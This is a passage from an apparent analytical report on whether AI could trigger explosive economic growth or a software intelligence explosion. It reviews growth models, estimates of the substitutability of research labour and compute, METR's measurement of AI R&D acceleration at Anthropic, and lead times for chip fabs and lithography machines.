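Weak links cause the delay because output can't run far ahead of what people produce while they still do some essential tasks. Once machines are superb at 80% of the tasks, improving them further adds little. Most of the gain comes from reducing the number of human tasks, which takes time even when the feedback loop speeds up every year. Once the last weak links are gone, nothing in the model holds growth back. But if 5% of tasks could never be automated, infinite productivity on the other 95% would raise output about 3.6-fold at an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people become more productive, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year.

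The in-between ending, where human tasks dwindle but never vanish, has an exact condition. Growth explodes if this number is greater than one:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

Here x is the yearly automation rate and 3% is the economy's initial growth, including population. Φ is about 0.95 for the historical pattern and about 2 for the computer industry. The historical pattern is only just below the threshold for an explosion, because at an elasticity of 0.3 that threshold is an automation rate of 1.75% a year and the measured rate is 1.7%. If the elasticity were 0.5 and the rest of the formula stayed the same, Φ would be 1.3. Even below the threshold, the economy would eventually grow by 19% a year, though it would take a very long time to reach that rate. So the model's forecast for the next few decades is fairly stable, but small changes in its inputs can determine whether it predicts an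 eventual explosion.

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, presents the argument for a wider audience. American growth has stayed near 2% for 150 years, even with the arrival of electricity, engines and the internet. Computers have 100 million times the transistors they had in the 1970s, but their users are not 100 million times more productive, partly because someone still has to decide which calculations are worth doing. Jones adds that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward, because breaking one link is enough to do serious harm. A criminal with a superhuman AI programmer could attack the financial system long before anyone automates the last human task. Kling (2026), in *AI links, 8/21/2026*, quotes Jones's warning that his perspective "will likely prove to be incorrect on many dimensions".

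### Why critics expect something faster

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The disagreement is mainly about the automation rate. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from data that end between 2017 and 2023, too early for AI that learns across many tasks to have affected them much. The blogger expects that, around the end of this decade, general-purpose robots will match a typical worker at every task that growth requires. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that is hard to automate include caring for a confused dementia patient at night, but an economy could grow very fast without automating that.

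Bayesian Investor also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This goes too far, because any input that remains scarce still limits growth. In the same post, Bayesian Investor expects energy to limit growth after 2030.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) criticizes the model for using a single stock of ideas that raises productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern. Real firms would aim their research at whatever was holding them back, because an improvement there helps most. This is a fair criticism, although firms have had the same incentive since 1950 and the historical automation rate already reflects it. The amount of research they can direct at a problem may change once AI does the research.

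Coey also notes that the model doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas. Feedback reaches research only through the output of the entire economy, so the model can't represent the software loop, in which better AI works on AI directly. This limits what the model implies about a takeoff, because an AI could become far more capable than any person while GDP grew by 6%.

A further objection is that some of the tasks may exist only because of how firms staffed by people are organised. Jones and Tonetti deliberately counted only work that firms already did in 1950, still do today and could in principle give to a person. Their elasticity also comes from firms staffed by people. Rewiring a renovated building, another of their examples, is awkward because the building was not designed for a machine to wire. A company that started from scratch with AI and robots might avoid many such weak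 links by organising its work differently, without automating them one by one. Coey similarly doubts that the model's deeper parameters would stay the same as AI improves. The argument is plausible but has little data behind it so far. It applies better to office routines than to a furnace or a cleanroom, which would be slow however the company was organised.

### Nine objections to explosive growth

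Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define explosive growth as world output rising to more than 130% of its previous peak within a year, about ten times the usual pace. Their case for it is that nobody can manufacture people, but if AI can do people's work, investment can increase every important input, and more output buys more of all of them. Ideas get harder to find, but with the best available estimate of how much harder, growth would still accelerate as long as doubling the machines (AI included) raised output by about 60%.

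They also show that explosive growth doesn't require new ideas. They estimate that an AI doing one worker's computation would cost around $15,000 at 2023 prices, assuming it needs about as much computation as a human brain. At that price, growth exceeds 30% a year if the economy saves a fifth of its income. This estimate leaves out the supply of chips. By their figures, an AI workforce the size of America's would need around 100 million H100 chips, the leading model at the time, but they assume the price stays the same however many are ordered.

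Against this they consider nine objections:

- regulation
- inputs that investment can't increase
- slow automation
- trouble aligning AI with what people want
- research that proves harder than expected
- gains that never show up in productivity statistics
- a preference for goods and services that people produce
- earlier technological revolutions that didn't speed up growth
- fundamental physical limits

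They judge that most of these are unlikely to be decisive. They take regulation most seriously because it could be enough to prevent explosive growth. But this would probably require lasting global coordination, even as the incentives to defect grew and training AI became cheaper. They find that people who argue from physical limits and scarce inputs usually don't specify how much growth those limits would permit. They also suspect that people who expect a strong preference for human work are not imagining AI that does the work really well.

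Their most useful contribution is the demand for a number, because whether a weak link prevents a takeoff or only ends one depends on how high the ceiling on output is. Output can grow very fast until it reaches the ceiling. At 30% a year, an economy would take two and a half years to reach a twofold ceiling and 13 years to reach a 32-fold one. At the same rate, it would take less than a year to achieve the 19% gain that Jones gives for all cognitive work.

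Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not this century. They admit that they searched harder for objections than for supporting arguments, and that their models extrapolate well beyond anything economists have observed. They leave some questions open, including physical bottlenecks in production.

### Research that cannot all happen at once

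All these models assume that any number of researchers can work at the same time, which favours an explosion. Even in Jones and Tonetti's model, whose forecasts are slow, doubling research spending always doubles the flow of new ideas immediately.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains why that can't hold without limit. An identical second factory doubles production, but a second team adds nothing if it writes the same paper as the first, so extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful pieces, do them simultaneously and combine the results. Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, imagines a robot factory that wants to double its productivity in ten minutes. No number of engineers could manage this with today's tools, because they would have to find an improvement,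 install it and test it, probably several times.

He therefore adds an input that he calls parallelization technology, meaning whatever lets more researchers work usefully at once. It includes accurate simulators that allow parallel tests and software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Effective research is then equal to the supply of researchers or to the number that this technology can keep usefully busy, whichever is smaller. The outcome after full automation depends on how quickly the technology improves:

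- If it keeps pace with the growing supply of AI researchers, the standard models are right and an explosion follows as they predict.
- If it falls behind the researchers but still improves faster than technology in general, the explosion comes more slowly.
- If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

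In AI research, this limit comes from serial work and coordination. Training runs and experiments involve steps that must happen in order, like the chains of dependent experiments in the dispute over Kelly's essay, and only an advance such as faster chips shortens each run. A million AI researchers also have to avoid duplicating one another's work, learn from each other's results and agree on what to try next. Copies of one model tend to share blind spots, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

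Trammell still thinks a technological explosion is probable, and he expects automated research to accelerate innovation greatly. AI researchers can share code and experiment logs instantly and don't need years of education, so the switch from people to machines could bring a large one-off jump in how many researchers can work together. Each AI researcher could also become more intelligent, which doesn't depend on adding researchers. Trammell's argument bears mainly on timing. Many forecasters infer from past data that software improves fast enough, relative to the research going into it, for the software loop to accelerate. If he is right, that rate of improvement is necessary for acceleration but not sufficient. Hardly anyone has studied how much ever larger groups of AI agents achieve in a fixed time. Trammell suggests measuring this by giving each group the same problem, such as training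 a small language model more efficiently.

### What the equations leave open

Growth models help expose the assumptions behind bad arguments. Unlimited AI labour implies unlimited growth only if the elasticity of substitution is at least one or no essential input stays scarce. A single weak link makes an explosion impossible only if nobody ever automates it or finds a way to do without it. Between these positions, the outcome depends on measurable things: the elasticity, how quickly the slow input can grow, how fast ideas become harder to find and how well research runs in parallel.

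The equations don't determine those values. Jones and Tonetti can state exactly when the economy in their model explodes, but their estimate of the automation rate isn't nearly precise enough to tell 1.7% from 1.75%. Better forecasts of AI progress may not settle the matter either. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' economic forecasts differ mainly because the experts disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive.

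An average for the whole economy is also the wrong number for a takeoff that begins inside a few AI companies. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones proposes going field by field, from cancer drugs to software design, and measuring the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. In the software loop, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and the chips that run the experiments matters most.

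## Statistical evidence: can research labour replace computing hardware?

The elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute determines how much slow chip factory construction would limit a takeoff. If automated researchers can keep finding better algorithms on the chips they already have, they can keep improving AI without waiting for new factories, turbines and permits. If better algorithms require ever larger experiments, progress will soon slow to the rate at which new hardware is built.

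### Four laboratories and 27 observations

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first empirical estimate of this elasticity for AI research. It uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The dataset has only 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year.

Their method relies on prices. A company that wants to do its research as cheaply as possible will use more of an input when it becomes relatively cheaper, and the size of the shift shows how easily that input replaces the other. The relationship they estimate is

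ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

Here K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the average wage, r is the price of a unit of compute and σ is the elasticity. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. If laboratories respond by using twice as much of it per employee, σ is 1. If they use only 1.4 times as much, σ is 0.5, and the two inputs are complements. Whitfill and Wu compare each laboratory mainly with itself over time, so permanent differences between the companies don't affect the result.

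They found an elasticity of 2.58, so halving the relative price of compute leads a laboratory to use about six times as much compute per employee. On this estimate, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not stop the software loop.

They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest models, calculated by dividing research compute by the compute used for training. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible under the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

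If the elasticity of substitution is below one, a fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on total research effort. Algorithms could then keep improving faster and faster only if each advance made the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion. If the elasticity is above one, an explosion is possible as long as AI labour grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

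### Why frontier experiments reverse the result

Both estimates come from the same purchases. Over the decade, compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories spent a growing share of their money on it. When one input can easily replace another, buyers spend a larger share on whichever becomes relatively cheaper.

But the compute used in the largest training runs grew faster than its price fell. Suppose the price of compute falls tenfold while the largest model needs a hundred times as much of it. An experiment using 1% of that model's compute then costs ten times what it did. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on them, as buyers do when they can't do without something.

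The choice between the two measures therefore depends on whether small experiments teach researchers enough about large models. The ability to extrapolate from small runs doesn't affect the result if it stays constant. If a run at a thousandth of full size has always been informative, laboratories get a thousand times as many useful experiments, but that number still doesn't grow while the number of chips is fixed. The bottleneck would ease only if AI researchers kept learning more from ever smaller runs.

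The data can't settle this question. Whitfill and Wu had no year-by-year data on research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every laboratory and year. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, as an explanatory variable and, divided by three, as part of the variable being explained. The equation accounts for 98% of the variation, but much of that fit follows automatically from this overlap.

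*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, cites a very different split for 2024, in which only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The paper calls the earlier findings inconclusive.

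The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. With data from 2020 onwards only, it falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below one. When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, it falls to 0.89. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but a value below one makes the inputs complements. Even so, complements this weak would hardly slow the early part of a takeoff. If labour and compute have equal weight, the ceiling at 0.89 is roughly 300 times the current pace of research.

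### Davidson's case against the bottleneck

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson, who led the analysis of the three loops, lists many reasons to doubt the compute bottleneck. He was responding to researchers at Epoch AI, who had borrowed an elasticity of 0.7 from studies of American manufacturing. At that value, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software progress at most about six times faster on today's chips. Progress would then slow as ideas became harder to find.

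He first questions the evidence. These estimates are hard to get right, and they usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. Applying them to a takeoff means extrapolating across many factors of ten, with a formula that economists chose partly because its mathematics is convenient. This is a good reason to distrust the sixfold ceiling, but the elasticity is uncertain in both directions, so the true ceiling could be lower as well as higher.

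Davidson also points out that economists find higher elasticities over longer periods. Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that companies eventually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise their work in days instead of decades. Enough of them could even do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads instead of running an experiment. Davidson offers this only as a toy example. AI researchers themselves run on chips, so an experiment done in their heads would use far more compute than one run normally. A more realistic reorganisation would need testing, which would use the same scarce compute and take serial time.

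Another reason is that the economic estimates measure the effect of more workers, whereas a takeoff would also bring smarter and faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. The median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, though, and even very talented researchers can lack data, as happens in particle physics.

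Researchers need compute to run experiments, but Davidson argues that a laboratory that doubles the efficiency of its algorithms can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. The software loop would therefore increase both labour and experiments, even with a fixed stock of chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier count, and efficiency doesn't increase their number because the frontier moves too. Davidson replies that the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it has not.

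Davidson also finds the ceilings hard to believe. Abundant researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, find much better ideas and optimise every layer of the software. A washing-machine factory offers no comparable opportunities. He thinks a maximum speed-up below 10 is implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible.

He admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. Some evidence from 2026 gives that position some support. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model whose training time programmers compete to reduce. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and the returns to spending on them fell much more slowly. This was one task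 with the agents of mid-2026, so it is little guide to what better researchers could do, but it shows that spending more on the same agents can quickly stop helping.

Finally, Davidson argues that AI can improve in many ways, and that only one of them needs to work without heavy computation. Better training data or better software around the model might be enough. The sceptics' strongest reply is that these easier methods may offer only limited gains. If a piece of code already uses 50% of a chip's potential, its efficiency can at most double. And if a system needs two processes that cost the same, making one of them free only halves the total cost.

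Davidson estimates that the elasticity is between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, limited compute would hardly slow the loop until AI labour was about 100,000 times the human contribution. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Davidson's point about the past ten years assumes that laboratories could have made the same progress with small models. Research on algorithms whose benefits depend on scale gives a reason to doubt this. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimate that algorithms for the main stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale, which over seven years would amount to gains of 610-fold and 17-fold respectively.

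Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a conversation between Davidson and his colleague James Tillman, discusses how some breakthroughs pay off only in large models. Two examples are the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and the mixture of experts, which sends each piece of text through only part of a model. An automated researcher with a small experimental budget might test the next such idea, see no benefit and discard it.

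If this pattern is general, training compute limits progress even when researchers have unlimited ideas. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is the AI's capability, A is the quality of its algorithms and T is the compute used to train it. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases C tenfold, but raising A further to a million adds nothing because the model is too small to benefit. Past algorithmic progress would then have depended on growth in compute, although it looks like a separate contribution in the usual statistics. This relationship would also explain why progress continued while near-frontier experiments became scarcer, since each remaining experiment was larger.

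Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more optimistic explanation. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have much more compute. They had little reason to look for ideas that would work only with little compute, and no way to test ideas that required more chips than existed. AI researchers who had to work on a fixed stock of chips would look for algorithms suited to those chips, as university laboratories already do. It is unclear whether they would find as much, since no leading developer has ever stopped adding compute.

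### Data as the scarce input

A common objection to the software loop is that good training data could run out. Some of what looks like algorithmic progress may be progress in data, as the researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025. Filtering low-quality text out of internet data helps a great deal, but most of that gain comes only once.

Davidson argued in 2026 that data bottlenecks would not stop an intelligence explosion. The best support for this is that developers can generate much of the most important data themselves. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, and AI systems could help design the tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think automation might greatly increase the supply of this data. They also cite evidence that most algorithmic improvements let a model learn more from the same data.

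This works best for tasks where a computer can check the answers, such as coding, and much less well for skills such as running a chip factory. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that affect the economy. The software loop depends only on the narrow ones, so it could accelerate while the AI remained mediocre at many practical tasks.

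Davidson doubts that a gap between laboratory skill and real-world skill would stop an explosion either. The gap would still matter for the hardware loops, because AI can shorten manufacturing delays only if it is good at manufacturing.

### How strong the feedback is now

The elasticity of substitution is hard to measure, so Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the current feedback is strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without growth in compute or human labour.

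For this they use ordinary elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Suppose algorithms become 1% more efficient. This affects further discoveries in two ways: later ideas build on earlier ones, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps with the research. Progress accelerates by itself if the two effects together raise the flow of new improvements by more than 1%:

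(direct effect on discoveries) + (effect on AI capability × effect of capability on discoveries) > 1

The direct effect alone is below one in every industry economists have studied, because ideas get harder to find, so the second effect has to make up the difference.

To attach numbers, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into a product of three terms that must exceed one.

- The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1.
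- The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5 on the scale they use, which comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.
- The response of research effort to capability is nearly unknown, so they solve for the value it would need.

That value is 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15%, so each additional point on the index must make research about 15% more productive. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

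The actual gain seems to be smaller than the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In spring 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported working about four times as fast with Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required a gain of nearly twelvefold.

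Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself, but they expect that the gain per point is rising. For instance, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points also does not show how much the latest point added.

The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is an overestimate, and it covers only human work, which is one of the inputs to research. If labour and compute each count for half of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour doubles the effort, which works out to about 4% per point.

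The threshold is just as uncertain. Its calculation assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but the paper also lists a 2026 estimate of ten times, which covers every stage of training. Using that estimate, with research inputs still tripling each year, would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research inputs are now growing much faster than before, the return to them is lower and the threshold is higher. The calculation shows what to measure, but it can't establish whether AI developers are above or below the threshold.

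Ramez Naam, a technology writer and clean-energy investor, is more sceptical and estimates that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak. If the threshold is 15%, that would mean a gain of only 1.5 to 3% per point.

Feedback loops can also run through revenue. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, which are used to make better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that such loops can make progress accelerate even when software improvements alone would not. But these loops depend on manufacturing more chips, so they are subject to lead times that a software takeoff would avoid.

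### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

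The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes models the company has not released. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Reasonable alternative analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestion that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

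METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot check these judgements because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of individual bottlenecks, the part most relevant to whether chips limit the loop.

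In Cotra's reconstruction, a doubling of the pace of overall progress implies a much larger increase in how fast researchers work. Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. If software alone doubles overall progress, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times after allowing for uncertainty about AI's share. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is one, a gain in labour counts only as its square root, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up ideas sooner, so she raises the present figure to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times.

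These figures allow a rough estimate of the elasticity. If researchers really do work twelve times as fast, labour and compute have equal weight, and algorithms improve two to three times as fast as before, the elasticity would be between about 0.55 and 0.84, with a ceiling anywhere from 2 to 40 times the old pace. Anthropic would already be close to its ceiling at the lower end of that range, but far below it at the upper end. The calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which would raise the estimate, and any growth in compute for experiments, which would lower it.

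Tadepalli argues that the growth in experimental compute was large. A company whose researchers become much faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips for their experiments. This is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out as an explanation. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

After allowing for the likely growth in research compute, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. The exact share is doubtful because the growth is inferred from Anthropic's incentives. But his objection matters for physical bottlenecks whatever the share is. Anthropic was buying chips throughout the period, so its record doesn't show how fast software would improve with a fixed number of chips.

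A doubling of pace also doesn't show that the pace will keep rising. AI could make research twice as fast but no faster, as happens in the growth models when feedback is too weak. Cotra thinks it is reasonable to expect compounding by default, and naively extrapolating it leads to superintelligence within a year. But the measurements cover only one year of acceleration, which is too short to distinguish a rising trend from a single jump.

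### How far software could improve

Even a self-sustaining software loop would end once its algorithms were about as efficient as physics and mathematics allow. Davidson and his co-authors estimate that effective compute could grow by about 12 orders of magnitude before reaching that limit. This would take about 25 years of ordinary progress at a threefold improvement each year, or 12 years at a tenfold improvement.

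Estimates of this kind compare the human brain, which learns a great deal with modest computation, with an ideal learner. One version uses the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 formula from DeepMind researchers that relates a language model's errors to its size and the amount of its training data. The formula favours smaller models trained on more data. Applied to brains, it implies that ours are far too large for a human lifetime of learning, and that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. Forethought's Tillman doubts the estimate because of this implication. A honeybee has about a million neurons, and nothing in the data on language models suggests that so small a network could master physics, however long it trained.

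If the room for improvement is smaller than 12 orders of magnitude, even a strong software loop could end early, as it does in Davidson and his co-authors' bumpy scenario.

### Outside the observed range

Another problem with the historical record is that laboratories added compute faster than people over the past decade. Cunningham and colleagues cite annual growth of four to five times in training compute and two to three times in staff. In a software takeoff, AI labour would instead multiply while the stock of chips stayed fixed. Forecasting a takeoff therefore requires estimating the effect of a thousandfold cut in compute per researcher, which more data from a period of rising compute per researcher would not show.

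Whitfill and Wu also assumed that AI had contributed no research labour before 2025, so their estimates describe human employees. AI systems doing research can work through the night, read every experiment log and run in as many copies as the chips allow. They might make better use of scarce compute than people do, or they might all propose the same experiments.

Experiments could provide better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to research teams and compare their progress, using AI agents instead of people to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The most informative test would give a team far more AI labour than usual and no additional chips. Only the companies have the models and data to run it, and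 they have commercial reasons to keep the result private.

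## Lead times for chips

If a company runs out of chips for its AI research, existing factories can make more, which takes months, or someone can build a new factory, which takes years. Estimates of how far hardware would slow a takeoff differ partly because some people are thinking of existing factories and others of new ones.

### From a decision to a finished chip

A chip factory, or fab, is a concrete and steel shell around a cleanroom, where filtered air keeps dust off the silicon. Contractors install the machines and connect them to power, gases and very pure water. Engineers then run test wafers until the chips are reliable enough to sell, a step called qualification. Each wafer is a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across that holds dozens of large chips. During the ramp that follows qualification, engineers increase both the number of wafers and the yield, which is the share of chips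 that work.

In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in April, chief executive C.C. Wei said that a new fab usually takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, or three to five years in all. In July, in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he put the lead time at five to seven years, which includes developing a new manufacturing process. His example was A14, the generation after the 2-nanometre process that TSMC introduced in late 2025. Making more chips of an existing kind does not require this development.

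Much of the work overlaps. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record setting quarter*, Wei said in January that customers need two to three years to learn to design a complex chip for a new process, and another one or two to qualify it and ramp up production. They can do much of this while TSMC is still finishing the process and preparing the factory. Factory owners also order machines long before the cleanroom is built.

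Companies rarely publish the length of each step, so some of the figures below come from single plants or from industry rules of thumb.

| Step | Time | What can happen meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Site, shell and cleanroom | Two to three years for the whole building phase, of which the shell took about 20 months at TSMC's first plant in Japan | Ordering machines, training staff |
| Delivery of lithography machines | About 18 months or more for most orders placed in July 2026 | All construction |
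| Installing machines and qualifying the process | At least 14 months at TSMC's second Arizona fab | Finishing other parts of the cleanroom |
| Ramp | One to two years | Selling the first chips |
| Processing a wafer | Three to four months | Starting thousands of other wafers |
| Packaging and testing | One to two months | Processing the next wafers |

The Arizona figure comes from TSMC's schedule. TSMC had finished building its second fab there by April 2026. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's October results call with a transcript, reports that TSMC was still moving machines in at that time and expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027. TSMC may have spent some of the interval waiting for machines.

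A fab also adds little to supply when it first starts volume production. TSMC's 2-nanometre process entered high-volume manufacturing in the last quarter of 2025. It accounted for 3% of the company's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third.

### Taiwan, Japan and Arizona

Three recent TSMC plants took between two and four years to go from the start of construction to production. In Tainan, Taiwan, TSMC broke ground on its first 5-nanometre plant in January 2018 and reached volume production about 27 months later. Its first Japanese plant, which makes older kinds of chips, took about 32 months, from April 2022 to December 2024. Its first Arizona plant took about three and a half years, from spring 2021 to the start of commercial production in the fourth quarter of 2024.

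Three plants are a small sample, but older data also show the United States as the slowest of the three countries. In a 2021 study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, John VerWey found that fabs built between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 584 days from the start of construction to production in Japan, 654 in Taiwan and 736 in the United States.

Permits account for part of the gap, and a shortage of skilled labour accounts for another part. In 2023 TSMC delayed its first Arizona fab because it could not find enough people who knew how to install the machines, and it sent technicians from Taiwan. In Tainan, the suppliers, the experienced contractors and the engineers who ran the last plant are all nearby. TSMC also starts each new process in Taiwan because the people running the production lines have to work closely with its research staff.

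The American disadvantage seems to be shrinking. Wei said in April that TSMC had learned a lot in Arizona and was more confident than the year before. In 2024 the company expected its second fab there to start production in 2028, and it now expects to start several months to a year earlier.

Expansions at an existing site can go faster still. 张 reports that in October TSMC announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028. That is 15 to 20 months after the announcement, less than Wei's minimum for construction alone. TSMC may have started preparing before it told investors. It is also adding to a cluster that already has roads, utilities and trained staff, and the process has been in production since 2022.

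### The machines that print the circuits

A fab cannot make chips without lithography machines, and only ASML makes the ones needed for the most advanced chips. Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines fire a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Mirrors then focus the light to print a pattern on the wafer. Immersion machines use longer wavelengths and print the less demanding layers.

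In July, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to increase capacity by 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring annual output to about 85 and then 110. It was considering the same percentage increases for immersion machines, starting from about 130 a year. In October, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in ASML's *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that the two increases would not meet demand and that some customers already wanted to order for 2029 and 2030.

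ASML can expand quickly for a maker of such complicated machines. Fouquet said EUV machine deliveries in 2026 were more than 50% higher than in 2025. According to the summary in Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), ASML could make both planned increases inside its existing factories. Much larger increases will probably require more buildings. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that construction of a second large campus in Eindhoven began on 8 September.

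ASML's suppliers have to expand too. Zeiss, in Germany, is the only company that makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, also German, makes the lasers. Each uses its own specialised equipment and needs time to train staff. If ASML doubled its assembly halls, it still couldn't finish more machines unless Zeiss made more mirrors.

A 30% annual increase in deliveries would also raise printing capacity by less than 30% a year, because the new machines add to a larger number already in use. Based on its annual sales, ASML had sold somewhat more than 300 EUV machines by the end of 2025. The planned deliveries would increase that total by a little over a fifth each year, so it would double in three to four years. Newer machines are faster. An EUV model due in 2027 processes 260 wafers an hour instead of 230, but ASML will make only small quantities of it that year.

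TSMC's finance chief said in July that he foresaw no bottleneck in the company's expansion, because it works with toolmakers well in advance. This is compatible with Fouquet's warning. A large customer that orders early can get its machines while others go without, but AI as a whole still faces the shortage.

### Packaging and memory

After the wafer is finished, an AI chip still has to go through advanced packaging. This step joins the processor and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips, on a shared base with very fine wiring. The two have to sit right next to each other because a processor without fast access to data is idle much of the time.

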